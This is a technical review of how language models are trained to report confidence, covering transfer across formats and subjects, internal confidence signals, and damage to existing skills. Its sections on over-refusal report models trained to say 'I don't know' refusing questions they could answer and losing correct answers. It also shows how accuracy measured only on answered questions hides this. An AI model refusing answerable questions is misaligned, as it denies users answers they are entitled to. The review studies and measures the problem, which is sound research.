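Steyvers and colleagues show that training can improve ranking on an unfamiliar dataset while making calibration worse. After GPT-4.1-mini learned to give numeric reports on the three training sets, its ranking (AUROC) improved by 0.04 to 0.06 on all three unfamiliar sets. Its calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical questions and from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal questions, but rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA.

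The way they built the labels may explain this. On MMLU-Pro, for example, 80% agreement among the samples might become a target of only 0.35. They also removed many of the questions on which all ten samples agreed, which lowered accuracy in the training data. They did not filter the TruthfulQA questions, which have only two options each, so a correction learned on harder questions could make the model's confidence on TruthfulQA too low.

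Yes-or-no reports show the same separation. Park and colleagues tested their TriviaQA-trained models on three other sets of factual questions without further training. The 3B model's *d′* rose from 0.27 to 1.17 on FreebaseQA, from 0.34 to 0.84 on NQ Open and from 0.19 to 0.60 on WebQuestions. But on NQ Open, its reports matched whether it answered correctly less often, falling from 82.8% to 62.4%. The model got only 22.6% of those questions right, and it now reported knowing the answers to too many of them.

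They also taught the 1.5B model facts about invented events, then trained its self-reports on TriviaQA. On the invented facts, *d′* rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which they take as evidence that the model checks what it knows instead of recognizing familiar topics. However, the model answered 51.1% of the questions correctly, and its reports were right 49.0% of the time, almost exactly what it would have scored by always saying "No". The *d′* of 0.65 must therefore rest on very few "Yes" responses, which makes it fragile.

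### When the report follows consistency

*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, published in September 2026, examines what a trained report tracks as the subject moves away from the training data. It covers ten small open models, each with LoRA and a linear head that predicts accuracy before the model answers. The questions are multiple-choice, and the models answer without reasoning first. This makes it possible to calculate accuracy exactly, as the probability of the correct option, instead of estimating it from samples. Output consistency comes from the same probabilities:

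$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \ln p_j}{\ln M}$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of option *j* and *M* is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. A report that follows consistency will be confident in this mistake.

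The five datasets were MMLU-Pro with four or ten options, medical questions with four, and arithmetic with four or ten. Each had separate topics for training and testing. The arithmetic test topics were close to the training topics, since the test problems fell between easier and harder training problems. The MMLU-Pro and medical test topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, were further from their training topics.

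Here is how the reports of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated with each quantity on held-out topics:

| Training and test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On medical questions, the head never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level expected from random guessing among four options. The true accuracy on many of these questions was far lower because the model reliably chose the same wrong option. A warning would have been most useful for these errors. The head's predictions still correlated strongly with accuracy (0.81), so the report was useful overall.

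Arithmetic could have differed for reasons unrelated to distance, so the next step was to test every trained model on all five datasets. The table gives the report's correlation with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, averaged over models. A positive value means the report follows accuracy more closely than consistency.

| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
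| Arithmetic | Science and medical | −0.14 |
| Science or medical | All five datasets | −0.13 |

Self-reports from the models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on other subjects. Reports from models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency on arithmetic too, so arithmetic questions alone don't produce accuracy tracking.

A finer analysis used text embeddings to measure how far each of 38,581 test questions was from its 100 nearest training questions. The further away a question was, the more the report followed consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. Distance therefore explains about a quarter of the variation, and embeddings are only one way to measure it. During training, the heads learned to follow consistency early and accuracy later, and they learned to follow accuracy only near the training questions.

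All but one of these comparisons use only trained heads, so they do not show that numbers or words would do any better. The exception is the before-and-after comparison mentioned earlier, which compares a trained head with an untrained written number.

### Adding a few correctness labels

If consistency carries over to new subjects and accuracy labels correct its mistakes, a developer might train on consistency first and then on correctness. Ni and colleagues do this with EliCal, which, like the previous experiment, uses LoRA and a head that reads the question before the model answers. The first stage trains the head on agreement among 20 sampled answers, which requires no answer key. The second stage continues training on a small set of questions with known answers, using the model's success rate as the target.

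The training data came from about 568,000 questions in five sets. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B on the test questions of those sets and on five new ones:

| Training labels | Familiar sets | New sets |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| Correctness on 1,000 questions | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| Agreement, then correctness on 1,000 questions | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| Correctness on all questions | 0.862 | 0.858 |

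With 1,000 questions graded, the two-stage method came close to the result from grading the full set. The format and the model stayed the same, so the gain comes from the labels and the order of training.

On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, the head trained only on agreement had an AUROC of 0.544, close to chance. After the second stage it reached 0.821. Correctness labels also helped on new sets. On PopQA, for example, they raised the AUROC from 0.746 to 0.917. Most of the new sets, like the training questions, draw on Wikipedia and ask for short answers, so they may not have differed much from the training data. The gains may therefore be consistent with the finding that accuracy tracking does not extend far beyond that data.

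MMLU is a harder test because its questions are multiple-choice. EliCal still outperformed training on correctness alone there, even when both methods used all of the roughly 560,000 correctness labels. This supports the idea that the agreement stage helps a report generalize to less familiar questions.

The method reduces the need for answer keys more than it reduces computing time. Sampling each training question twenty times produces more than 11 million responses. But two samples per question worked equally well, with AUROCs of 0.844 on familiar sets and 0.848 on new ones. Using two would cut the total to about 1.1 million responses.

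### What to run

A useful test changes one column at a time and keeps the trained model fixed. Each change exposes a different failure:

| Change | What to measure | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the request, keep the answer | Spread of each answer's score, and AUROC for each wording | The report depends on the training prompt |
| Keep the request, supply a different answer | Change in score between right and wrong answers | The report reflects only the question |
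| Ask for another kind of report | AUROC or *d′*, compared with the untrained model | The model has learned one way of responding, not a general judgement |
| Change the subject | AUROC and ECE separately | The ranking no longer works, or the old confidence values no longer fit |
| Select confident answers on the new subject | AUROC within that group | The report follows consistency and misses confident errors |

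To test new wordings, the tester should collect the answers once and then ask for the confidence in each answer using ten or more wordings that were not in the training. Each wording should keep the same scale and come at the same point relative to the answer, because changing either would also change the kind of report. If software applies a threshold to the confidence, the tester should also count how many answers cross it when only the wording changes.

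The test of confident errors uses only the questions on the new subject for which at least nine of ten sampled answers agree. Some of these agreed answers will be right and others wrong, but all will be about equally consistent. A report that depends only on consistency will therefore have an AUROC near 0.5 within this group, even if its AUROC on all the questions is high.

Every cell needs simple baselines. For yes-or-no reports and abstention, these are the scores from always answering "Yes" and always answering "No". For confidence scores, a classifier given only the question's text shows how much of the ranking comes from recognizing hard questions. Every cell also needs the untrained model's report as a baseline, since some subjects are easier to judge than others.

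Measuring calibration on a new subject requires graded answers. With 400 of them, the margin of error for overall accuracy is about 5 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a large shift in average confidence but not to check ten confidence bins separately. The grading rule must stay the same across columns. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, switching from lenient to exact matching lowered measured accuracy by 10.6 points on three datasets, which would look like overconfidence even if the reports had not changed.

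To find out which training condition helps, a developer can then train on one wording or twenty, one kind of report or two, and one subject or several. The total number of training examples should stay the same, because a more varied training set is usually also larger. To test the effect of wording, the developer can train two copies of the model on the same questions and labels, one with a single wording of the request and the other with twenty, and test both on wordings that were in neither training set.

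## Why formats generalize differently

Many of the results so far fit an account with two parts, a signal and a readout. The signal is information about how likely an answer is to be right, which forms in the model's hidden states as it answers the question. Each report format has a readout, a learned mapping from the hidden states to a number, word, token or score. This account is an interpretation, and no experiment has tested all of it.

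If **h** is the hidden state and $r_f$ is the readout for format *f*, the report is

$$c_f = r_f(\mathbf{h})$$

Training can change either part. If it makes right and wrong answers easier to tell apart in **h**, reports in every format should improve. If it changes only $r_f$, the other formats should not change. Training that changes **h** can also make another format worse, because that format's readout may not suit the new hidden states.

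To find out whether training changed the signal or the readout, a developer can hold the answers fixed and fit a new linear head to the hidden states before and after training. The signal has improved if the head's AUROC rises along with the report's, while a rise in the report's AUROC alone means the readout has improved.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a forecasting model's written probabilities separated right forecasts from wrong ones about as well as a head did (AUROC 0.758 and 0.756), but they were too high. The model was right only 70% of the time when it wrote 0.93, and 44% of the time when it wrote 0.75. A better readout could correct these values without changing the underlying signal. Ranking can also fail, and the AUROC of the written probability fell to 0.587 on questions from an unfamiliar source, Al Jazeera.

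### Where confidence appears in a prompted model

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for a confidence signal inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. They showed the model a trivia question, its own earlier answer, a line break, and then a request to choose one of ten confidence phrases. At the line break, the model has processed the answer but not the request. If the hidden state there controls the later report, the model must have computed its confidence before reading the request.

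They altered the hidden state at the line break in four ways:

| Method | What they did | Effect on the report |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Added the average difference between high-confidence and low-confidence trials, or subtracted it | Confidence rose or fell, most strongly at layers 21–25 |
| Patching | Blanked out the answer, which cut confidence to the lowest category, then restored the original state at the line break | About 24% of the lost confidence came back |
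| Ablation | Replaced the state with an average over many trials | Partial disruption |
| Swapping | Inserted the state from another question with the opposite confidence | Confidence moved towards that of the other question |

The same changes had almost no effect at the next token. Swapping is the most informative of the four because it tests whether the line break holds more than a copy of the answer. Swaps between questions with opposite confidence shifted the report much more than swaps between questions with equal confidence. If the line break held only a copy of the answer, both kinds of swap should have disrupted the report about equally. Patching restored only a quarter of the lost confidence, so the line break is probably one of several routes by which confidence reaches the report.

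The information then moves to the last token before the report, where steering worked best at layers 30–35. With a short request for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking that token's attention to the line break changed about 21% of the reports. Blocking its attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control. With the longer request for a phrase, blocking the last token's attention to the line break had no effect beyond the control, but blocking attention to the line break from every token after it changed 20%. The information therefore seems to pass through the words of a long request, so the wording could affect it.

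The pattern also held when Gemma gave a number from 0 to 100, when it answered mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and when Qwen2.5 7B chose phrases. Magistral Small reasons before answering. In that model, patching and swapping worked but ablation did not, probably because the written reasoning contained the same information.

The requests for numbers and phrases have the same text up to the line break, so the hidden state there is identical for a given question and answer. The experiments show that both reports depend on this state, but not that they depend on the same part of it. To test whether they do, someone could find the steering direction with phrases and apply it while the model writes a number.

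### From confidence to abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether internal confidence also affects what a model does. They gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain, and steered the hidden state just before the answer. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest towards high confidence. They estimated that about two thirds of the effect came from moving probability between the real answers and the abstention option, and about a quarter from a change in how much confidence the model needed before answering.

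The steering direction came from comparing questions where Gemma strongly favored answering over abstaining with questions where it favored answering only weakly. The direction's effect on abstention is therefore unsurprising, and is weaker evidence for a general confidence signal than the swapping experiment.

In correlational tests on four models, they measured two kinds of confidence before giving the models any option to abstain: a phrase the model chose, and the rescaled probability of its answer. The two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict abstention even when the other was known. In Gemma, the hidden state before the answer explained 39% of the variation in the phrases and 58% in the probabilities, and most of what it explained about one was independent of the other. The signal is therefore probably several related quantities, and different readouts can draw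 on different ones.

Both studies examined prompted models that were not trained to report confidence. Training changes the weights, so a model trained to report numbers and one trained to report phrases would no longer have the same hidden state at the line break. Training might strengthen the existing signal or improve how the model turns it into a report. It might also bypass the signal by teaching the model which kinds of question are hard. Repeating the swaps on one model before and after training would help distinguish these possibilities.

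### What the shared signal measures

A signal shared by several formats might not be a pure estimate of correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models for an answer and a confidence report, then asked separately whether to show the answer to a user or abstain. These are the results for four models that answered without reasoning, on two sets of multiple-choice questions:

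| Confidence measure | AUROC for correctness | Median extra AUROC for the decision to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | 0.53–0.65 | 0.13 |
| Number | 0.51–0.68 | 0.20 |
| Answer probability | 0.62–0.80 | 0.02 |

Both written formats predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness. This could happen even if the reports measured only correctness, because a model might abstain whenever its report falls below a threshold. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the written confidence that answer probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision, but it predicted correctness at close to chance. Written confidence may thus reflect the model's readiness to stand by an answer as much as the answer's chance of being right. If so, training on correctness labels would have to change what information the report depends on, as well as correct its scale.

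Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models already contain information about their own accuracy but that their written confidence doesn't reflect it. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found one direction in the hidden states that predicted accuracy and another that predicted written confidence. The two were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04. They then used the first direction to estimate accuracy and steered the written confidence to match, which reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven without retraining the model.

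The success of this correction is better evidence for a readout problem than the angle is. If $\mathbf{w}_1$ and $\mathbf{w}_2$ are the weights of two linear scores, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the covariance of the scores is

$$\mathbf{w}_1^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}_2$$

Two scores with perpendicular weights can still be correlated. For example, if two coordinates have a correlation of 0.8, so do a score that uses only the first and a score that uses only the second. The two directions also came from different prompts, one that asked only for answers and one that asked only for confidence. When Miao and Ungar measured the directions by another method, their cosine reached 0.26 with the confidence-only prompt and fell to −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence together. The angle therefore depends heavily on the prompt and the measurement method.

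### Why numbers and comparisons can fail to transfer

Steyvers and colleagues found no transfer between giving confidence as a number and choosing which of two questions the model is surer it can answer correctly. They take this as evidence against a single underlying signal, which seems to conflict with the experiments on Gemma. But a shared signal doesn't guarantee transfer. If training on numbers improves only the readout that produces numbers, it won't improve comparisons.

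Part of the improvement in numeric reports clearly came from correcting the training labels for accuracy, which taught the model which numbers to write but did not improve its ranking of the answers. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on raw agreement among its samples, without this correction, the AUROC on familiar subjects was almost the same (0.01 higher), but the ECE was 0.27 higher. The training as a whole also raised AUROC by 0.17 on familiar subjects, and that gain could have come from the signal or the readout.

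The two reports also depend on different information. When a model gives a number after its answer, it can use a hidden state like the one at Gemma's line break, but no such state exists yet when it makes a comparison. In Kumaran and colleagues' line-break experiments, the hidden state at the token just before the answer explained about 20% of the variation in later written confidence, compared with about 75% at the line break, and changing the earlier state had no effect on the report. The earlier state was more informative in the multiple-choice abstention study, where the model had already read the options. A comparison also requires the model to weigh two estimates against each other, which it never practises when trained on single answers.

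This explanation fits the transfer that Park and colleagues found between two similar judgements about one question. It also fits the gains from joint training, which might lead the model to develop a signal useful for both reports. However, those gains could also come from the larger training set. Llama 3.1 70B has public weights, so researchers could fit heads to its hidden states before and after each kind of training to see whether the signal improved.

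### Words with a meaning and tokens without one

Some formats may transfer better than others because their readouts start out closer to the internal signal being reported. A report made with two tokens depends on the difference between their output vectors. For "Yes" and "No", pre-training has already shaped this difference, which may point partly along the signal. For two new tokens with random vectors, the difference starts out almost unrelated to the signal. In a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction averages about 0.012 in absolute value. Training must then find the right direction from graded answers, and if there are few of them, it may pick up features specific to the training questions instead.

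If this explanation is right, known words should need fewer examples than new tokens, and new tokens should lose more performance when the subject changes. In the closest test, Li and colleagues compared number classifiers that started from random weights with ones that started from copied weights. The random start lowered AUROC by 0.054 on familiar questions and 0.040 on unfamiliar ones, so it hurt learning in general but didn't make the ranking transfer any worse. The calibration results fit the prediction better, since the difference in ECE grew from 0.029 on familiar questions to 0.079 on unfamiliar ones.

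Other results suggest that a relevant meaning isn't essential. The arbitrary names that Lin, Hilton and Evans tested did as well as ordered words, perhaps because a usable vector matters more than what the word means. The special token in GrACE also transferred well between trivia and science questions. None of these experiments varied a special token's starting vector and then tested it on a different subject, so the starting vector's effect on transfer is uncertain.

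A developer can avoid much of the risk by copying the vectors for "Yes" and "No" into the two new tokens. In the same context, the new tokens then start with the same confidence score as the original words.

### Random heads and distorted features

A new head can cause a different problem when the rest of the model trains with it. Suppose a logistic head with weights **w** gives an answer a confidence of $\hat{p}$, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the hidden state is

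$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{h}} = (\hat{p} - y)\,\mathbf{w}$$

Training moves **h** opposite to the gradient, so **h** moves along **w** for right answers and against it for wrong ones, even if **w** is random and unrelated to the signal. The model can therefore learn to separate its training answers along this arbitrary direction, without the head learning the useful one. The same weight changes may affect unfamiliar questions differently, so the head may fail on them.

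*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) proposes training the head alone first, then the whole model. By the time the hidden states can change, **w** already points in a useful direction and the errors are smaller. This method averaged 68.9% accuracy on ten image-classification tests that differed from the training data, compared with 66.2% when only the head was trained and 59.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. It was also the most accurate on familiar data, averaging 85.7%.

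Work on language models found some limits. *Parameter-Efficient Tuning Makes a Good Classification Head* (2022) argues that training the head alone may not produce a good enough starting point when the new task differs greatly from pre-training, so the hidden states still have to change a lot. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) found that training the head first makes its weights larger. This helps keep the hidden states close to their original values, but it can worsen calibration. For example, if the weighted sum for an answer doubles from 1.6 to 3.2, its confidence rises from 0.83 to 0.96, while the ranking of the answers stays the same. A standard rescaling corrects this, and a confidence head would need it more than most classifiers.

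If feature distortion affects self-reports, a randomly initialized head trained together with all the model's weights should transfer worse than one trained alone before the other weights are updated. Self-reports given as numbers or ordinary words should be less affected, since they use the model's existing language-modelling head. Kadavath and colleagues trained a new head together with all the weights and found that its calibration was poor on some unfamiliar tasks, but they didn't compare it with a head trained in two stages.

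Changing the hidden states doesn't always harm transfer. Li and colleagues got better results on unfamiliar questions when they trained the model's internal layers than when they trained only a classifier, though the model with trained layers used existing number tokens instead of a randomly initialized head. The two-stage training by Ni and colleagues also fits the prediction, because the head had learned to predict agreement before it saw any correctness labels. But the first stage also supplied far more training data, so the improvement may not have come from the head's better starting point.

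### One wording in training

If every training example contains the same instruction, a model can learn the task without using the instruction, and the skill is then tied to that one template. In 2022, *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* reported an early case of this in Google's mT5 model. After training on a task with the answers "True" and "False", the model began to give the same kind of answer to trivia questions. This behavior appeared at the very start of fine-tuning.

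In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) studied the problem using Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then gave it prompts that renamed the four moves. For more varied training, they replaced the commands with different random words in each example and explained in the prompt what each word meant.

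| Success rate | One set of commands | Varied commands | Varied commands and written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original commands | 98% | 91% | 100% |
| Letters for commands | 0% | 92% | 97% |
| Numbers for commands | 0% | 89% | 98% |
| Larger grid with two boxes | 19% | 9% | 40% |

The model trained on one set of commands could still play, but it ignored instructions to use different ones. When the prompt asked for numbers but the game accepted only the original commands, it succeeded 93% of the time. Training on varied commands fixed this but didn't help with harder puzzles. Performance on those improved only when the training examples also included reasoning.

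Training on a single instruction doesn't always make a model more sensitive to wording. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, using either a short or a detailed instruction. The table gives the standard deviation of their ranking score across ten other wordings. A lower value means the score is more stable.

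| Model | Before training | Short instruction | Detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

The two smaller models became much more stable. For the 8B model, neither change was statistically clear, but the difference between the two instructions was.

These results are compatible because the two studies changed different things. Choi reworded the request but kept the meaning of "Relevant" and "Irrelevant", so a model that ignored the new wording would still answer correctly. In the Sokoban study, the new instructions changed which output was correct. A trained self-report may therefore remain accurate for a paraphrased request such as "How sure are you, from 0 to 100?" but fail when the request reverses the scale. A model trained to write 90 for a confident answer might still write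 90 when asked for the chance that the answer is wrong.

Direct evidence on trained self-reports is scarce. Steyvers and colleagues trained each kind of report with one fixed form of response, so dependence on that template could explain some of the failure to transfer between them. In prompted models, wording can also determine whether confidence affects behaviour. In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma to abstain when its confidence was below a given threshold. With their original wording, it abstained on only 34.4% of questions even at the highest thresholds. They then tried 20 paraphrases, 13 of which led Gemma to abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

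How the evaluator reads the report can also change the result. Choi scored the 8B model's written answers on a product-search task and found that training seemed to make the model more sensitive to wording. The effect disappeared when Choi instead scored the probabilities of the two permitted labels, even though the model wrote a valid label more than 99% of the time. A test of a verbal category or special token should therefore check the written report and its probability separately.

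### Habits attached to numbers

Numbers bring habits from pre-training, such as a preference for round values. A simple way to represent this is to split the raw score for each number *i* into two parts:

$$s_i = b_i + \mathbf{u}_i^\top \mathbf{h}$$

Here $b_i$ is the model's general preference for the number, and the second term depends on the question and answer. If the signal is weak, the second term varies little and the model gives the same few numbers every time. This could make a numeric report fail while another format still works. On one multiple-choice exam, Kumaran found that more than 98% of the numbers from Gemma 4 31B were 100, but the phrases it chose for the same answers still varied enough to analyze.

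Training can change how many distinct values a model reports with little effect on the quality of the reports. Steyvers and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.05 to their target confidences. GPT-4.1-mini then used 81 distinct values on trivia questions, compared with 12 when it was trained without the noise. Across the three familiar subjects, AUROC was 0.76 with noise and 0.77 without it, and ECE was 0.04 and 0.05. The model trained without noise may have used so few values because it copied its targets, rather than because of a habit from pre-training. With ten samples per question, those targets could take only 11 values for each subject.

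Wang and colleagues trained RLCR models on mathematics. The models' reports ranked answers much less well on general questions than on mathematics, but clustered about equally on both. If these number habits explained the poor transfer, the reports should have clustered more on the general questions, because the signal is likely to be weaker on unfamiliar subjects. Pre-trained knowledge of numbers can also help, as the copied number vectors did for Li and colleagues. So far, the evidence that number habits cause clustering is stronger than the evidence that they cause poor transfer.

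## Measuring and limiting damage to existing skills

Training a self-report can cause four kinds of interference, each with its own measurement:

| Damage | What to measure before and after training |
|---|---|
| Fewer correct answers | Share of all questions answered correctly |
| Refusal of questions the model could answer | Share of previously correct answers that become refusals |
| Worse general text or instruction following | Scores on ordinary benchmarks and format checks |
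| Stray reports | Share of responses with a report nobody asked for |

Comparing the trained model with the original gives the total change, but any fine-tuning can cause some of that change. The tester therefore also needs a model trained on the same questions without the report. Zhu, Ma and colleagues ran this control on LLaMA3-8B in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024). The original model answered 66.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly. Training it to refuse questions it didn't know the answer to lowered this to 45.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning alone lowered it to 55.0%, which is more than half of the same drop.

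Each general skill needs its own score, because an average across skills can hide a loss in one of them. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) studies a related kind of fine-tuning, which changes how models produce random outputs rather than how they report on themselves. Across 12 models, average scores rose on three general benchmarks and barely changed on TruthfulQA, but arithmetic got worse. Instruction following also needs a separate score, since a model that adds "I'm fairly confident" when asked for a one-word answer has broken the requested format.

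Refusals are hard to count because some responses are ambiguous. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models about items added to Minecraft after the models were trained. One model replied that copper horse armor doesn't exist and therefore gives 0 armor points. A lenient grader might count this as a refusal, even though the response never states that the model lacks the information. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) describes another ambiguous case, in which models refuse to answer a question about an image but attempt an answer in the same response.

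No published experiment appears to directly measure self-reports that show up where they aren't wanted. One risk is that a model trained on a single kind of response will use it everywhere, as mT5 did when it began answering trivia questions with "True" or "False". A model can also learn to give a response only when instructed to. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. Without this instruction at test time, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. A self-report tied this closely to its instruction is unlikely to show up where it isn't wanted, but it also won't show up unless someone asks for it.

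Tests for stray reports should include long texts. If a special token has a 0.1% chance of appearing at each step, it will appear at least once in about 39% of texts with 500 tokens.

### Counting known and unknown questions

Here are imaginary results for 100 questions. The original model answers 60 correctly, which count as known, and 40 incorrectly, which count as unknown.

| Before training | Right after | Wrong after | Refused after | Total |
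|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 50 | 4 | 6 | 60 |
| Unknown | 5 | 15 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 19 | 26 | 100 |

The model refuses 6 of the 60 known questions, an over-refusal rate of 10%. It also gets 4 of them wrong, and correctly answers 5 questions it used to get wrong. Overall accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, but accuracy on the questions it still answers rises from 60% to 74%. Reporting only accuracy on answered questions would make it look as if training had improved the model.

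Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, use these transitions to separate better answers from better refusals. If the original model made *W* errors, and training fixes *F* wrong answers, breaks *B* right ones and withholds *A* wrong ones, the error rate among the *n* questions still answered is

$$r = \frac{W - (F - B) - A}{n}$$

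In the example, this is (40 − 1 − 20)/74, or about 26%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the refusals, 77% of which fall on unknown questions, compared with 40% if refusals were random.

Some answers can change from right to wrong by chance if the model samples its responses. To avoid counting this as damage, the tester can make the model always pick its most probable token, or run the original model twice to see how many answers change without any training.

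### Over-refusal in ordinary words

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, popularized training on the gap between a model's knowledge and the questions in its training data. They fine-tuned the model on the correct answers, each followed by "I am sure" if the model's original answer had matched the answer key and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. The loss covered both the answer and the phrase. They calculated accuracy only on the questions the model didn't refuse, so their accuracy figures couldn't reveal over-refusal.

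Zhu and colleagues tested a version that replaces the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", alongside their own method, CRaFT. These are the results for LLaMA3-8B. The remaining responses in the last two columns are refusals.

| Test questions | Outcome | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Trained refusals | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Right | 66.8% | 55.0% | 45.4% | 43.5% |
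| TriviaQA | Wrong | 33.2% | 38.1% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| Natural Questions | Right | 40.3% | 21.0% | 17.2% | 19.0% |
| Natural Questions | Wrong | 59.7% | 48.5% | 25.6% | 27.5% |
| MMLU | Right | 66.8% | 69.5% | 63.9% | 53.3% |
| MMLU | Wrong | 33.1% | 30.5% | 21.6% | 9.6% |

On Natural Questions, which was not in the training data, the model was right on 40.2% of the questions it still answered after refusal training, almost the same as the original model's 40.3%. It lost more than half of its correct answers without becoming more reliable. The training mix probably contributed to this loss, since it contained four "I don't know" examples for every ordinary one. The losses were much smaller on MMLU, where the researchers used LoRA instead of training all the weights, though the task also differed.

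They blame two conflicts in the training data. Similar questions can get opposite labels because the model answers one correctly and misses the other. The labels can also become outdated because fine-tuning brings out knowledge the model already had. In one test, a short round of training raised the model's probability of the correct option on 69% of the MMLU questions where it had been below one half. On TriviaQA, where they measured success over ten sampled answers, the comparable figure was 12% to 23%, so outdated labels may matter less there.

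CRaFT drops unknown questions on which the model is improving and teaches it to refuse those where its answers vary most. It scored higher than ordinary refusal training on a measure that combines right and wrong answers, but it gave fewer correct answers on MMLU and TriviaQA, so on those sets it mainly made the model more cautious. *GRAIT* (2025) traces over-refusal to the gradient from "I don't know" examples, which makes the model more likely to refuse other unknown questions but can also make it more likely to refuse known ones.

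Newer comparisons hold the number of refusals fixed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained three models from 2024 and 2025 with R-Tuning and two reinforcement-learning methods, TruthRL and UCPO. For each trained model, they built two alternatives that answer the same number of questions. One kept the original model and withheld the answers that a head scored lowest. The other first trained the model only to answer correctly, then fitted a new head to it. These are the average error rates among answered questions, over three models and three datasets:

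| Training method | Trained refusals | Original model and head | Accuracy-trained model and head |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TruthRL gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. It beat the original model fitted with a head because it improved the answers. About 84.3% of its refusals were on questions the original model got wrong. When the researchers instead withheld the original model's answers based on how much its samples differed in meaning, 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong.

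Over-refusal was also hard to adjust. Raising TruthRL's reward for a refusal from −0.5 to 0.5 and retraining changed the model's answer rate by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings. If the self-report comes from a head, a developer can change the answer rate by moving a threshold.

The order of training can also matter. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), teaching a model to refuse unsafe requests and then to refuse questions it didn't know the answer to substantially reduced its general ability and how often it answered correctly. The reverse order preserved both. Developers who add knowledge refusals to a finished chat model could cause the same damage, because such models have usually had safety training already.

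### Accuracy against calibration in reinforcement learning

A reward that combines correctness and confidence can also make the model's answers less accurate. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration when a model is overconfident. Right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so making them more likely raises average confidence. Calibration requires lowering average confidence, which makes the right responses less likely.

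Let *R* be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let *φ* be the response's confidence. If *c* is the average confidence and *ℓ* the calibration loss, the agreement between the two gradients is

$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{accuracy}}, \nabla J_{\text{calibration}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}(R, \phi)$$

The covariance is positive by assumption, and the derivative is positive when the model is overconfident. The result is negative, so a small step towards one goal is a step away from the other.

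The proof treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target for its confidence, even though training changes both. This assumption decides the result. Suppose a right response with confidence 0.95 and a wrong one with 0.85 are equally likely, so accuracy is 0.50 and average confidence is 0.90. Raising the wrong response's probability to 0.6 lowers average confidence to 0.89, but it also lowers accuracy to 0.40, so the gap grows from 0.40 to 0.49. With a squared loss and a moving target, the agreement becomes

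$$2(c - a)\,\big[\text{Var}(R) - \text{Cov}(R, \phi)\big]$$

where *a* is the accuracy. This can't be negative for an overconfident model, because the covariance equals the variance times the difference in average confidence between right and wrong responses, which is at most 1. The conflict is therefore not a general law, and the experiments are better evidence for it than the proof.

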